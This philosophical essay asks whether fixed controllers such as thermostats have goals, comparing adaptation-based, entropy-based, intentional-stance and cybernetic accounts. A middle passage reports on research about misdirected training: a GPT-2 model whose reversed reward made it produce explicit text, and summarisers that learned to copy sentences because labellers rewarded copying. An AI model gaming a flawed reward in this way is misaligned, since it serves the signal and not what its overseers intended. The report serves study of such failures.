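The main argument for the premise is that if a system has a goal, something about the system must distinguish what it aims at from whatever else it causes. When the thermostat switches on a gas heater, the room gets warmer, but the heater also makes a noise and adds to the gas bill. A system that aimed at warmth would change its rule if switching on the heater stopped warming the room, and would keep its rule if the heater became silent. The thermostat keeps its rule in both cases. Kenton and colleagues argue more generally that only a system that would adapt can be said to be trying to influence a variable systematically.

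An obvious reply is that the thermostat has a temperature sensor and no microphone. It also uses the sensor's reading to push the room back towards 20 degrees when it is too hot or too cold, even against disturbances its designer never thought of. The rock in the pipe can't do this, since it doesn't grow when more water flows. Classifying the thermostat with the rock seems to miss something important.

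The thermostat's correction doesn't count under the criterion because it happens inside the rule. The arrow from reading to command is an object-level arrow, and the criterion depends on whether the rule itself would change. A modeller might try to represent the thermostat more fairly by leaving the reading out of the model and letting each round start where the last one ended. The command's mechanism then becomes how often the heater is on, instead of the rule "on when cold", and this frequency depends on how the room works. A draughty room is cold more often, so the heater runs more. A reversed heater on a cold day makes the room so cold that the command stays on permanently. Algorithm 1 would now draw an arrow from the temperature's mechanism to the command's mechanism.

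But the arrow isn't terminal. An arrow is terminal only if the response disappears when the command no longer affects anything, which we can test by disconnecting the heater. If an experimenter then holds the room at 16 degrees for a day by other means, and at 24 the next day, the thermostat still calls for heat throughout the cold day and stays off throughout the warm one, although its commands do nothing. It responds to the temperature, not to its own effect on the temperature. So the algorithms still find no agent, even in a model that counts the extra running time as a response.

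This seems to me the best case for the premise, because it identifies a real respect in which the thermostat's behaviour is not for the sake of warmth. But someone who thinks the thermostat has a goal can accept the experiment and deny that it settles the matter. In a working house, the thermostat's switching changes the same temperature that causes it to switch, and on some accounts of goals, this kind of loop is enough for having one. Disconnecting the heater removes the loop, so it is unsurprising that the remaining behaviour does not look goal-directed.

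Part of the disagreement is about what we want from the word "goal". The description "it aims at 20 degrees" correctly predicts what the thermostat will achieve when someone opens a window, if the heater is powerful enough, but predicts the wrong result when someone reverses the heater. Predicting the effect of an open window may be enough for someone who wants to describe a heating system in normal use. Someone who wants to know what a system would do if its actions had different effects has good reason to demand adaptation.

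### A driver with reversed steering

People also fail when their actions start having the opposite effect. Suppose someone has secretly reversed a driver's steering. When the car drifts right, she turns the wheel left, which sends the car further right, so she turns harder. For a moment, she behaves like a thermostat whose heater has been reversed. If this failure shows that the thermostat isn't an agent, why doesn't it show the same about her?

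NASA wanted to know how people would control a craft after part of its control system failed. Weir and Phatak (1967) studied a laboratory version of this problem for NASA in *Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics*. They used data from experiments by J. I. Elkind and his associates, in which a person moved a small control stick to keep an error on a display as small as possible. Without warning, the equipment changed how the system responded to the stick. It did this only when the old and new systems had roughly the same output, so that no jump on the display would reveal the change.

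In Weir and Phatak's model, built from these data, the operator first applies the old rule to the new system, which makes the loop unstable if the sign has reversed. The operator then makes large corrective movements and finally settles into a rule that suits the new system. Weir and Phatak show five changes between simple systems, three of which reversed the sign, and each time the operator adapted within about 3 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 80 metres in that time. These are single runs, and the operators faced many such changes in a random order, so an unsuspecting driver might take longer.

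If the driver crashes within those 80 metres, we learn little about whether she is an agent, because she had no chance to revise her rule. The same is true of the adapting mouse that had only a single run on ice.

Research on intention supports the same conclusion. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) requires that intent not depend on achieving the desired result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes intention depend on the agent's beliefs, represented as a subjective causal model. The driver steers left to go left because her model of the car is out of date, so her action has a reason even though it has the wrong effect.

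Attributing a goal and a belief to a fixed thermostat adds nothing to the rule "on when cold", because nothing that happens to the thermostat can change the supposed belief. Its design assumes that switching on warms the room, and Miehling and colleagues describe its model of outcomes as "implicit in design". If that assumption is wrong, one could say that the thermostat has a sensible goal and a false belief, and this description would fit its commands perfectly, but so would the rule alone.

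To tell the two apart, we can let both continue under the new conditions, with feedback about what their actions do, and compare the rules they settle on. This also answers the objection that the thermostat fails only because nobody told it about the heater. Its sensor registers the room getting colder after each command to heat, which is the same kind of evidence the driver gets through the windscreen, but only the driver can use it to revise her rule. Kenton and colleagues note that, strictly, measuring a settled rule with complete precision would take infinitely many rounds. For a simple thermostat we don't need to run them, because we can see from the wiring that past readings don't affect the rule.

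The test doesn't require the driver to regain control every time, or even to realise what has happened. Operators in Elkind's experiments lost control altogether in about half of the attempts where the new system was itself unstable. Weir and Phatak suggest several causes, including errors that grew too fast or ran off the edge of the display. They also cite experiments with less dangerous changes, in which people adapted within 2 to 3 seconds without consciously noticing the change. So when the definition requires a system to be "aware" of a change, we should take this to mean that information about the change can reach its policy.

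Undoing the reversal should also distinguish the driver from the thermostat. If someone secretly restores the steering after the driver has mastered the reversed version, Weir and Phatak's model predicts that she will at first make errors again, because she will still be using the rule she learned for reversed steering. The thermostat will heat the room correctly from the first command, because it never changed its rule, which suits a working heater.

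## Can a fixed controller get its goal from whatever made it?

Kenton and colleagues assess the thermostat alone and also together with its creation process, which is whatever design, evolution or training produced a system's policy. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The thermostat and its creation process therefore adapt when taken together, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent.

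Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, though they admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient. If they are right, a device that never changes its rule could still get a goal from whatever made it.

### Adding the designer to the system

The proportional controller has gain k and is connected to a heater that changes the room's temperature by b degrees per unit of command. A designer who knows that b = 1 can build controllers with k = 0.5. If she learns that b = −1, she can use k = −0.5 instead. An experimenter who varies b before each design will find that the gain changes with it. But if the designer learns that her controllers will sit unconnected in a museum, b gives her no reason to prefer one gain to another, so the gain no longer responds to b. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms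 test for this pattern, so they identify a decision here.

The finished controller is the same, but the model now describes how the designer chooses gains instead of how one device turns readings into commands.

The experimenter has to reverse the heater before the design is complete. Reversing it in a house that already has a thermostat is too late for the designer to respond, like changing the mouse's ice overnight for a single run. If many customers' heaters were reversed and their complaints reached the factory, next year's thermostats might be different, but those already on the wall would stay the same.

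Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Training on the original ice could have produced the mouse that always goes right, and training on the slipperier ice would have produced one that always goes left.

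### What a reflex inherits

A reader of the group's online summary asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He compared it to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers, and said the same of an ant's decision to fight.

In thoughts he described as half-developed, Everitt also suggested studying "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from the process that made them. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify but a human would, because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. By this standard, an ordinary thermostat would not be a proper agent, but the ideal self-correcting thermostat would be, because it learns which way its commands move the temperature.

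The paper attributes agency only to the thermostat and its creation process together, although the word "inherits" suggests that the thermostat itself has some. The thermometer example offers a way to connect these two readings, because the decision moves from the blueprint to the instrument when the modeller leaves the blueprint out. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism variable is the workshop's way of turning blueprints into instruments, which stays the same if people adopt a new temperature scale. Leaving the blueprint out makes the mechanism variable cover the whole process that determines which thermometers exist, including the designer's choices, and that process does respond to the new scale.

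Kenton and colleagues state the general rule that if a model omits a real decision but includes its direct effects, the algorithms label those effects as decisions. Likewise, if the model omits a real utility but includes its direct causes, the algorithms label those causes as utilities. So if a modeller leaves out the designer's plan but keeps the controller's gain, the gain is labelled a decision. On this reading, inherited agency is a label the product receives when the model leaves out whoever made the choice. *A Phylogeny of Agents* summarises a broader claim by researchers at Google DeepMind that whether something counts as an agent depends on the boundaries, variables and goals the observer chooses.

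The inherited goal also depends on the model, and it can be remote from what the device does. Suppose a firm makes thermostats for profit, and comfortable rooms bring in sales. If the firm were guaranteed the same sales however its thermostats worked, it might stop adapting them to customers' heaters. That would show that comfort mattered to the firm only as a way to make money, so the algorithms would label profit as the utility. If the modeller leaves out sales and profit, they would label comfort as the utility instead. Similarly, if burnt hands made no difference to how many offspring people had, evolution would stop favouring the reflex that protects hands. The reflex's inherited goal would therefore be leaving offspring, with protecting the hand only a means to it.

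### Whose goal does the thermostat miss?

If the system includes the maker, it has a goal, and we can ask whether that goal is the wrong one. Suppose the maker wanted to keep the room at 20 degrees, as the residents did, and somebody later reversed the heater. The maker's goal hasn't changed, but the thermostat was built for a controlled process that no longer exists. We could call the thermostat misdirected, like a letter sent to an old address by someone who still wants to reach the same person. This is a capability failure, because the maker had the intended goal but lacked information about the heater.

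The verdict changes if the maker wanted something else. Suppose an electricity company designs thermostats that secretly hold rooms at 17 degrees to reduce demand, although the residents set them to 20. If the company knew that some heaters worked in reverse, it would design thermostats that held those rooms at 17 too. The thermostat and its maker together are then competently pursuing a goal the residents never intended. The residents can therefore fairly call the system misdirected, although the company would say it works perfectly.

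### A reversed sign in the training itself

A sign reversal can also happen during the creation process. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at OpenAI, where researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue short book excerpts in a positive and happy way. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

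Training on the reward alone could have produced high-scoring nonsense, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's writing. The full reward was

R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

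A change to the code then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They probably mean that reversing all of R would have turned the penalty into a bonus for text the original model would hardly ever write, and that the second reversal turned it back into a penalty. The training objective was then −r − β log(π/ρ), which favours low-scoring text but still keeps it close to natural language.

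With the correct signs, the best possible policy multiplies each continuation's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β = 1 and the original model is equally likely to write a cheerful continuation with r = 1 and a grim one with r = −1, ideal training makes the cheerful one about 7 times as likely as the grim one. Reversing the reward changes the multiplier to e^(−r/β), which makes the grim one about 7 times as likely as the cheerful one. A string of gibberish that also has r = −1 but was originally a million times rarer than the grim continuation remains a million times rarer, so the reversed training produces fluent text of the wrong kind.

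The result was worse because labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. With the sign reversed, such text became the most rewarding, and the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. With the correct sign, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time on the sentiment task, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

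The bug was, in effect, an accidental mechanism intervention. It reversed which text earned reward while the policy could still change, and training produced a very different policy. If we count the model and its training as one system, that system adapted and so was an agent. Its goal was low-scoring text, the opposite of what the researchers intended, so it was misdirected. If we also include the researchers, the verdict changes again, because they wanted cheerful text throughout and had no way to notice the error in time. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, could have helped by letting any labeller halt training.

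The two reversals also require different fixes. The old thermostat works again once the heater is restored. Correcting the sign in the code doesn't change the finished model, because its parameters already encode the result of the reversed training, so the model needs to be trained again.

The creation process can also be aimed at the wrong goal without any bug. In the same project, the researchers trained models to summarise news articles and online posts. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some seem to have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The main models learned to copy whole sentences, and did so 98% of the time for the news articles. Labellers preferred the news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, but the researchers disagreed and concluded that the labellers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

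For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues' training process used a fixed proportional controller to hold the trained model at a set distance from the original. If the model moved too far away, the controller raised β by up to 2% per step, which strengthened the penalty for distance. If a bug had turned that penalty into a bonus, raising β would have driven the model further away, and the controller would have raised β again. So a training process can adapt as a whole even though one of its parts has the same weakness as the thermostat.

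### Functions that a device can fail to perform

Some philosophers use history to explain how a thing can have a purpose and fail at it. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is to do Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts pump blood and thump, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Likewise, the thermostat is on the wall because it keeps the room warm, not because it clicks.

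Wright's second condition, read strictly, fails once the heater cools the room, because warmth is no longer a result of having the thermostat. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this problem by defining an organ's function as, roughly, what earlier organs of its kind did that explains why organisms still have them. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and sperm have the function of fertilising an egg although few ever do. In Millikan's account, an artefact can also derive its function from its maker's intentions, so the thermostat still has the function of holding the room at 20 degrees even when the heater cools it.

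Millikan's account also refers to the conditions in which things of a given kind historically performed their functions, which helps distinguish two ways a thermostat can fail. A thermostat with a stuck switch is itself defective, but if the heater is reversed, there may be nothing wrong with the thermostat except that its design didn't allow for those conditions.

Historical theories usually agree with Kenton and colleagues' second answer, but not always, because the second answer depends on what the maker would have done in other circumstances. For example, a craftsman might copy an old thermostat without understanding it, and he would have made the same copy even if the heater behaved differently. He and the thermostat together wouldn't adapt. Yet on a historical theory his copy may have a function, since people kept making that kind of thermostat because it worked. To find an agent, we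 would have to include in the creation process the people who kept the designs that worked and abandoned the others.

In 1976 Christopher Boorse raised a problem for Wright. A scientist notices that a hose is leaking gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak persists because it knocked him out, and it caused his unconsciousness, so Wright's account seems to give the leak a function. A similar worry applies to creation processes. The scientist would have repaired the hose if the gas had been harmless, so whether the leak persists depends on its effects, but nobody wanted him unconscious. A history that is sensitive to effects isn't enough to show that anyone was aiming at them. Kenton and colleagues' theorem avoids such cases by assuming that only decisions respond in the relevant way.

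### Is the maker's goal the device's own?

Having a function doesn't imply having a goal. A doorstop's function is to hold a door open, and it fails if the floor is too slippery, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to hold the door. Historical theories can explain why this counts as a failure, but they don't show that the doorstop pursues anything.

The same difficulty arises when the system includes the process that created the device. The person who chose the doorstop would have chosen a heavier one for a heavier door, so the person and the doorstop together adapt. The rock in the pipe is also part of an adaptive system if a plumber picked it for its size. Nearly every product of competent design is then part of an agent, and the thermostat's ability to measure and correct the temperature makes no difference. Kenton and colleagues can accept this, since they attribute agency to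 the whole system, not to the doorstop. But then the second answer doesn't give the thermostat a goal of its own either, because the goal belongs to the larger system that contains it.

Accidental duplicates make the problem sharper. Suppose a storm blows scraps of metal together into an exact copy of the thermostat and leaves it connected to a heater. The copy keeps the room at 20 degrees as well as the original does. But nobody designed it, and the storm would have produced the same device even if the heater had cooled the room. If goals come from creation processes, the original has a goal derived from the process that made it and the duplicate has none, although no test of the two devices could tell them apart. The duplicate could gain a goal as soon as somebody finds it and keeps it because it works, since that person would have thrown it away if it had cooled the room.

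In Donald Davidson's 1987 example, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical double of him. Millikan had already considered such a double and accepted that it would have no beliefs or intentions, because it would have the wrong history. Everitt's distinction allows the more attractive answer that the double would be a proper agent from the start, whatever its history, because it could learn that its steering was reversed and change how it drove. History matters only for devices like the thermostat, which can't adapt by themselves.

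The autonomy view in biology gives another reason to deny that a machine's goal is its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that a user or designer assigns the function of a hammer, thermostat or engine from outside. An organism's purposes arise from within, because its parts help maintain the organisation that keeps those parts working. A thermostat and a cell may both hold a quantity steady, but the thermostat's target doesn't help keep the thermostat in existence. They treat this as one consideration among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

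One objection is that human goals also have an outside source. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and parents and teachers gave them many of their other goals. A defender of the autonomy view can reply that what sustains a goal now matters more than where it came from. People must eat to stay alive, and they have tastes only while they are alive, whereas a thermostat is not harmed by missing its target temperature.

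Being a proper agent is different from having a goal of one's own in the autonomy sense. The self-correcting thermostat is a proper agent, but it pursues a target that somebody else chose and gains nothing from reaching it. A simple cell might have its own goals without being a proper agent. It maintains itself, so its purposes arise from within, but if evolution has fixed its responses, it may cope with a reversal no better than an ordinary thermostat does.

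## What do other accounts of goals say about the same controller?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that can give an ordinary thermostat the highest possible score. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who helped develop MEG, had both worked on the adaptation criterion earlier. Several older accounts also attribute a goal to a working thermostat, but they differ on what happens to that goal when the heater starts to cool the room.

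### Predicting the commands from a goal

MEG measures how well we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises a given utility function. A system can pursue a goal without being good at it, so the prediction can't simply be that it always makes the best choice. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take every average utility that the system could achieve and, for each one, find the most random policy that achieves it. From this set they pick the policy that best predicts the system, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

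MEG = max E[Σ (log π*(D) − log(1/n))].

Here π*(D) is the probability that a policy in the set assigns to the system's actual choice D, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the system's decisions, E averages over its behaviour, and the maximum is over the policies in the set.

For a single decision, each of these policies picks an option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. If β is 0, the policy is equally likely to pick any option. It almost always picks the best option if β is large and positive, and the worst if β is large and negative.

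Suppose a thermostat controls a heat pump with two commands, "heat" and "cool". The room is at 18 or 22 degrees, equally often, and each command moves it by 2 degrees. The utility is 1 if the room reaches 20 and −1 if it doesn't. The thermostat heats at 18 and cools at 22, so the room always reaches 20. A policy with a very large β predicts each command with a probability close to 1, so the logarithm is close to 0. Random guessing gives each command a probability of ½, whose logarithm is −0.69. The score is therefore ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

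Suppose an installer sets up the reversing valve backwards, so that the "heat" command cools the room and the "cool" command heats it. At 18 the thermostat calls for heat and the room falls to 16. At 22 it calls for cooling and the room rises to 24. Every command is wrong, so a policy with a large negative β predicts them all, and the score is 0.69 again.

| Share of commands that are right | MEG | Signed version |
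|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues work out the 80% case for a mouse that usually goes towards the cheese. They also note that the worst possible policy can score as highly as the best. This fits their idea that MEG reflects how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, since 24 wrong commands in a row are as improbable by chance as 24 right ones. They suggest adding a minus sign to the score when a policy does worse than random, for anyone who would rather call it negatively goal-directed, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

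We can't tell from the unsigned score whether the reversed thermostat is failing at its old goal or pursuing the opposite one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged, so the score for reaching 20 degrees always equals the score for avoiding 20 degrees. The signed score distinguishes the two goals but favours the opposite one. After the reversal, the thermostat gets −0.69 for reaching 20 degrees and +0.69 for avoiding it.

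That result is odd, since nobody has changed the thermostat. This happens because the formula calculates expected utility from what the commands actually do. Unless the modeller includes the old heat pump in the model, the set of hypotheses leaves out the possibility that the thermostat wants 20 degrees but wrongly believes that "heat" warms the room.

The result also depends on the machine the thermostat controls. If an on/off thermostat is connected to a heat pump that removes 4 degrees, in a room that loses another 2, it makes the wrong choice at 18 degrees and the right one at 22, so its score for staying close to 20 falls to 0. If the modeller allows any utility function of the final temperature, the score rises back to 0.69, because the room ends at 12 or 20 and never at 16, as it would if the thermostat were trying to avoid 16. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily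 on the choice of variables. At the extreme, every deterministic policy gets a perfect score for aiming at its own actions, so the thermostat gets one for "calling for heat when it is cold", whatever the heat pump does. They recommend treating a score as the evidence that a set of variables provides.

Achieving an easy goal is little evidence that a system has that goal. One of their experiments used a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, and they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for reaching the goal was 37.8 with one square and between 16.8 and 21.4 with more. If the residents were equally comfortable anywhere from 16 to 24 degrees, either command would satisfy them and the thermostat would score 0.

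In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues compare MEG with the adaptation criterion. They prefer MEG because it gives a degree instead of a yes or no, and because they could compute it for simulated worlds. They also object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Whether the same mouse counts as an agent depends on whether the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms or draws an ordinary causal model.

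"Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges one main drawback, which is that MEG describes a system only under the conditions where it was measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. The paper suggests that also measuring MEG under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leaves this to future work.

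The heat pump shows roughly what this would do. Suppose half the houses in a town have reversed heat pumps, and we score each thermostat design across the whole town, after allowing enough time for a thermostat to detect whether its heat pump is reversed. The fixed thermostat gives the right commands in only half the houses, so the goal of 20 degrees doesn't help predict its commands, and it scores 0. A self-correcting thermostat gives the right commands in every house and scores 0.69. Measured this way, MEG would match the adaptation criterion on both devices.

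### Treating the thermostat as if it had beliefs

The idea of judging goals by how well they predict behaviour comes from Dennett (1981), whose *True Believers* describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as most people do when predicting when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. One of his modest examples is the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough.

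Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system, as beliefs, all the relevant truths that its experience has made available. A thermostat with a reversed heat pump has received hours of readings in which the room got colder after each call for heat. By Dennett's rule, it ought to believe that calling for heat cools the room, and if it wants 20 degrees, it should stop calling. The prediction fails because the thermostat keeps calling for heat.

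The prediction would hold if we attributed to the thermostat a false belief about the heat pump, but Dennett says a false belief needs a special story about how it arose, made up mostly of true beliefs. We can tell such a story about the driver with reversed steering, because she has driven many cars that steered normally. We can say only that somebody built the thermostat for a different machine, which is an explanation from the design stance. The design stance also predicts every command correctly, before and after the reversal, so a follower of Dennett has good reason to use it instead.

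Dennett grants the thermostat only about half a dozen beliefs and desires. He doubts that any is specifically about a boiler, because the same mechanism could control something else. On this view, saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees partly describes how someone connected it, and reversing the heat pump changes that connection.

Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and he thinks no single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and no others. Saying that the animal wants food is justified because it groups those cases together. The thermostat would fail this condition even in a normal house, since one simple mechanism explains every command it gives.

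Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate which stance to take towards a system. They describe a "device" by its rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour. In their simulated grid, this method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent. They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between the two, because "heat if it is below the setpoint" and "keep the temperature near the setpoint" are about equally simple.

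Applied to the heat pump, the formulas from their experiments give the agent description only a narrow edge over the device description. Suppose the working thermostat has received 12 cold readings and 12 warm ones, and has given the right command each time. A device has a separate habit for each kind of reading. The probability that an unknown habit produces 12 identical commands is 1/13, so the probability for both habits is 1/169. An agent with a known goal has only one unknown, its error rate, and the probability of 24 right commands is 1/25. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 0.87. But if 20 degrees is only one of ten equally likely goals, and the other nine fit badly, that probability drops to 0.40.

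After the reversal, a cold room just gets colder, so the thermostat receives 24 cold readings and calls for heat 24 times. A device now needs only one habit to do this, and the probability that it would give these 24 commands is 1/25. The probability for an agent is also 1/25, because the formula allows any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent and treats 24 wrong commands as just as likely as 24 right ones. With a single candidate goal, the odds are therefore even. A prior that excluded agents who usually choose the worse option would count heavily against the goal of 20 degrees. Orseau and colleagues also allow an agent to have a mistaken model of its environment, but this alone wouldn't change the odds. If the agent expected "heat" to warm the room, all 24 commands would be right given its model, and their probability would still be 1/25.

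Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, a system with very few possible behaviours already has such a short description that adding a goal can't shorten it. That is true of the thermostat, but Orseau and colleagues can reply that this is why they treat it as a borderline case. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident, like the rock that blocks the pipe. This objection is harder to answer, and it also applies to MEG. If a modeller listed ten possible sizes for the rock and only one blocked the water, the rock would score ln 10, about 2.3, far more than the thermostat.

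The two sides disagree most about complicated fixed policies. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a policy network that plays at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Its full description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. For Orseau and colleagues, it doesn't matter that the network only reacts, whereas the adaptation criterion would require the network to change its play if the rules changed.

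### Correcting disturbances

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argue that some machines, such as a target-seeking torpedo, are intrinsically purposeful. They don't count a clock, because its movement has no final condition to reach, or a gun, because someone can fire it at random. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal guides the next action.

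By Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition, a working thermostat's behaviour is clearly teleological. After the reversal it no longer is, because the feedback is now positive, and they say that positive feedback adds to a signal instead of correcting it. Yet they also describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots, turns back too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses the goal. They still speak of a goal here, even though they say the machine's feedback has become positive at certain frequencies. They compare the machine to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who spills a glass of water on the way to his mouth.

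These examples suggest capability failure, but neither is quite like the reversed thermostat. The overshooting machine still turns towards the light, only too late and too far, and the patient chose to drink before his hand began to shake. The reversed thermostat acts in the wrong direction from the start. To say that it misses a goal, we need to identify the goal from something other than its present feedback.

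Later philosophers made the role of disturbances more explicit. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Ernest Nagel (1961) held, roughly, that a system is directed towards a result if, under a range of different conditions, its behaviour would have changed so that it still produced that result. The book *The Things We Do* similarly treats a car's cruise control as purposeful because it varies its actions to counter unpredictable disturbances.

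Sommerhoff and Nagel's test resembles the adaptation criterion, because both depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Sommerhoff and Nagel consider a change in the thermostat's surroundings, such as an open window, while Kenton and colleagues consider a change in what its actions do, such as a heater that now cools the room. A fixed thermostat passes Sommerhoff and Nagel's test but fails the adaptation criterion. Once the heater is reversed, the thermostat also fails Sommerhoff and Nagel's test, since it no longer compensates for anything.

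On this view, a thermostat can lose its goal when someone reverses the heater and regain it when someone restores the heater, though the thermostat itself hasn't changed. A defender can accept this by saying that the goal belongs to the whole loop of thermostat, heater and room. In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car chasing a man to run him down, and wondered what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism was steering. Reversing the steering would reveal a difference, because only the person could learn to steer again and resume the chase.

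Israel Scheffler raised a related difficulty in 1959. A cat may crouch in front of an empty mouse hole, with no mouse there to send it signals. If the cat still has the goal of catching a mouse, then having a goal doesn't require a working loop between the animal and its target, and the obvious place to look for the goal is inside the cat.

### A target inside the device

If a goal is something inside the system, a change to the heater needn't affect it. The thermostat's setpoint is an obvious candidate for such a goal, because it is still 20 after the reversal and still helps determine each command.

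Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a formal account of this kind. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision-maker that can't see the full state of the world and receives rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. To try to match a machine to a POMDP, Biehl and Virgo assign each of the machine's internal states a belief, which consists of probabilities for the possible states of the world. The match is consistent if each new input moves the machine to a state whose assigned belief is the one Bayes' rule requires, and if the machine's output is always the best action given the belief assigned to its current state.

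The thermostat easily meets both conditions. We can treat it as having two internal states, one standing for certainty that the room is cold and the other for certainty that it is warm. Each reading puts it in the corresponding state. Its commands are optimal if the problem rewards "heat" in a cold room and "cool" in a warm one.

Whether a consistent interpretation exists depends only on the machine, and Biehl and Virgo stress that an agent may have the wrong model of its environment and still act optimally according to that model. The thermostat can therefore still be interpreted as having the goal of 20 degrees after the reversal, with a model in which "heat" still warms the room. If the model allows for occasional draughts, hour after hour of cooling is extremely unlikely but possible. If heating always works in the model, the cold readings are impossible under it, and the consistency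 conditions place no requirement on what the machine does next. In both cases the interpretation remains consistent, and the thermostat's failure counts as a capability failure.

However, other interpretations also fit the thermostat. A problem in which "heat" cools the room and the reward is for moving away from 20 degrees rewards exactly the same actions, "heat" in a cold room and "cool" in a warm one. The thermostat solves that problem equally well, even in a normal house where "heat" warms the room. It also solves a problem in which every action earns the same reward, as does any machine. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, so they can say which goals are consistent with a thermostat, but their definition doesn't select one of those goals.

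The dial doesn't settle the choice on its own either. With a negative gain and a normal heater, the room moves away from 20, the temperature set on the dial. 20 is a target because the thermostat sends the command "heat" below that temperature, and the command means that the room should be heated. The heat pump no longer gives the command that meaning. The meaning might come from the designer's plan or from the conditions in which such devices normally work, as in the historical theories of function, but then the goal isn't entirely inside the device.

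### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property the system has independently of the model.

One of their arguments concerns how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For the thermostat, the candidates include 20 degrees in the room, 20 degrees at the sensor and the residents' comfort. An experiment can distinguish some of these. If someone puts a warm lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat lets the rest of the room get cold, so it regulates the temperature at the sensor. Distinguishing 20 degrees at the sensor from the electrical signal it always produces would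 require interfering with the sensor, and then the same question could be asked about the next link in the chain.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that behavioural measures fail to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of purpose. For example, if there is no cheese in the grid, MEG gives a score of 0 both to a mouse that is looking for cheese and to one that is wandering about. They object that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. This seems a weak point against MEG, since a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence either way. Their point about the mice is stronger, because one of them may well want cheese even though both score 0.

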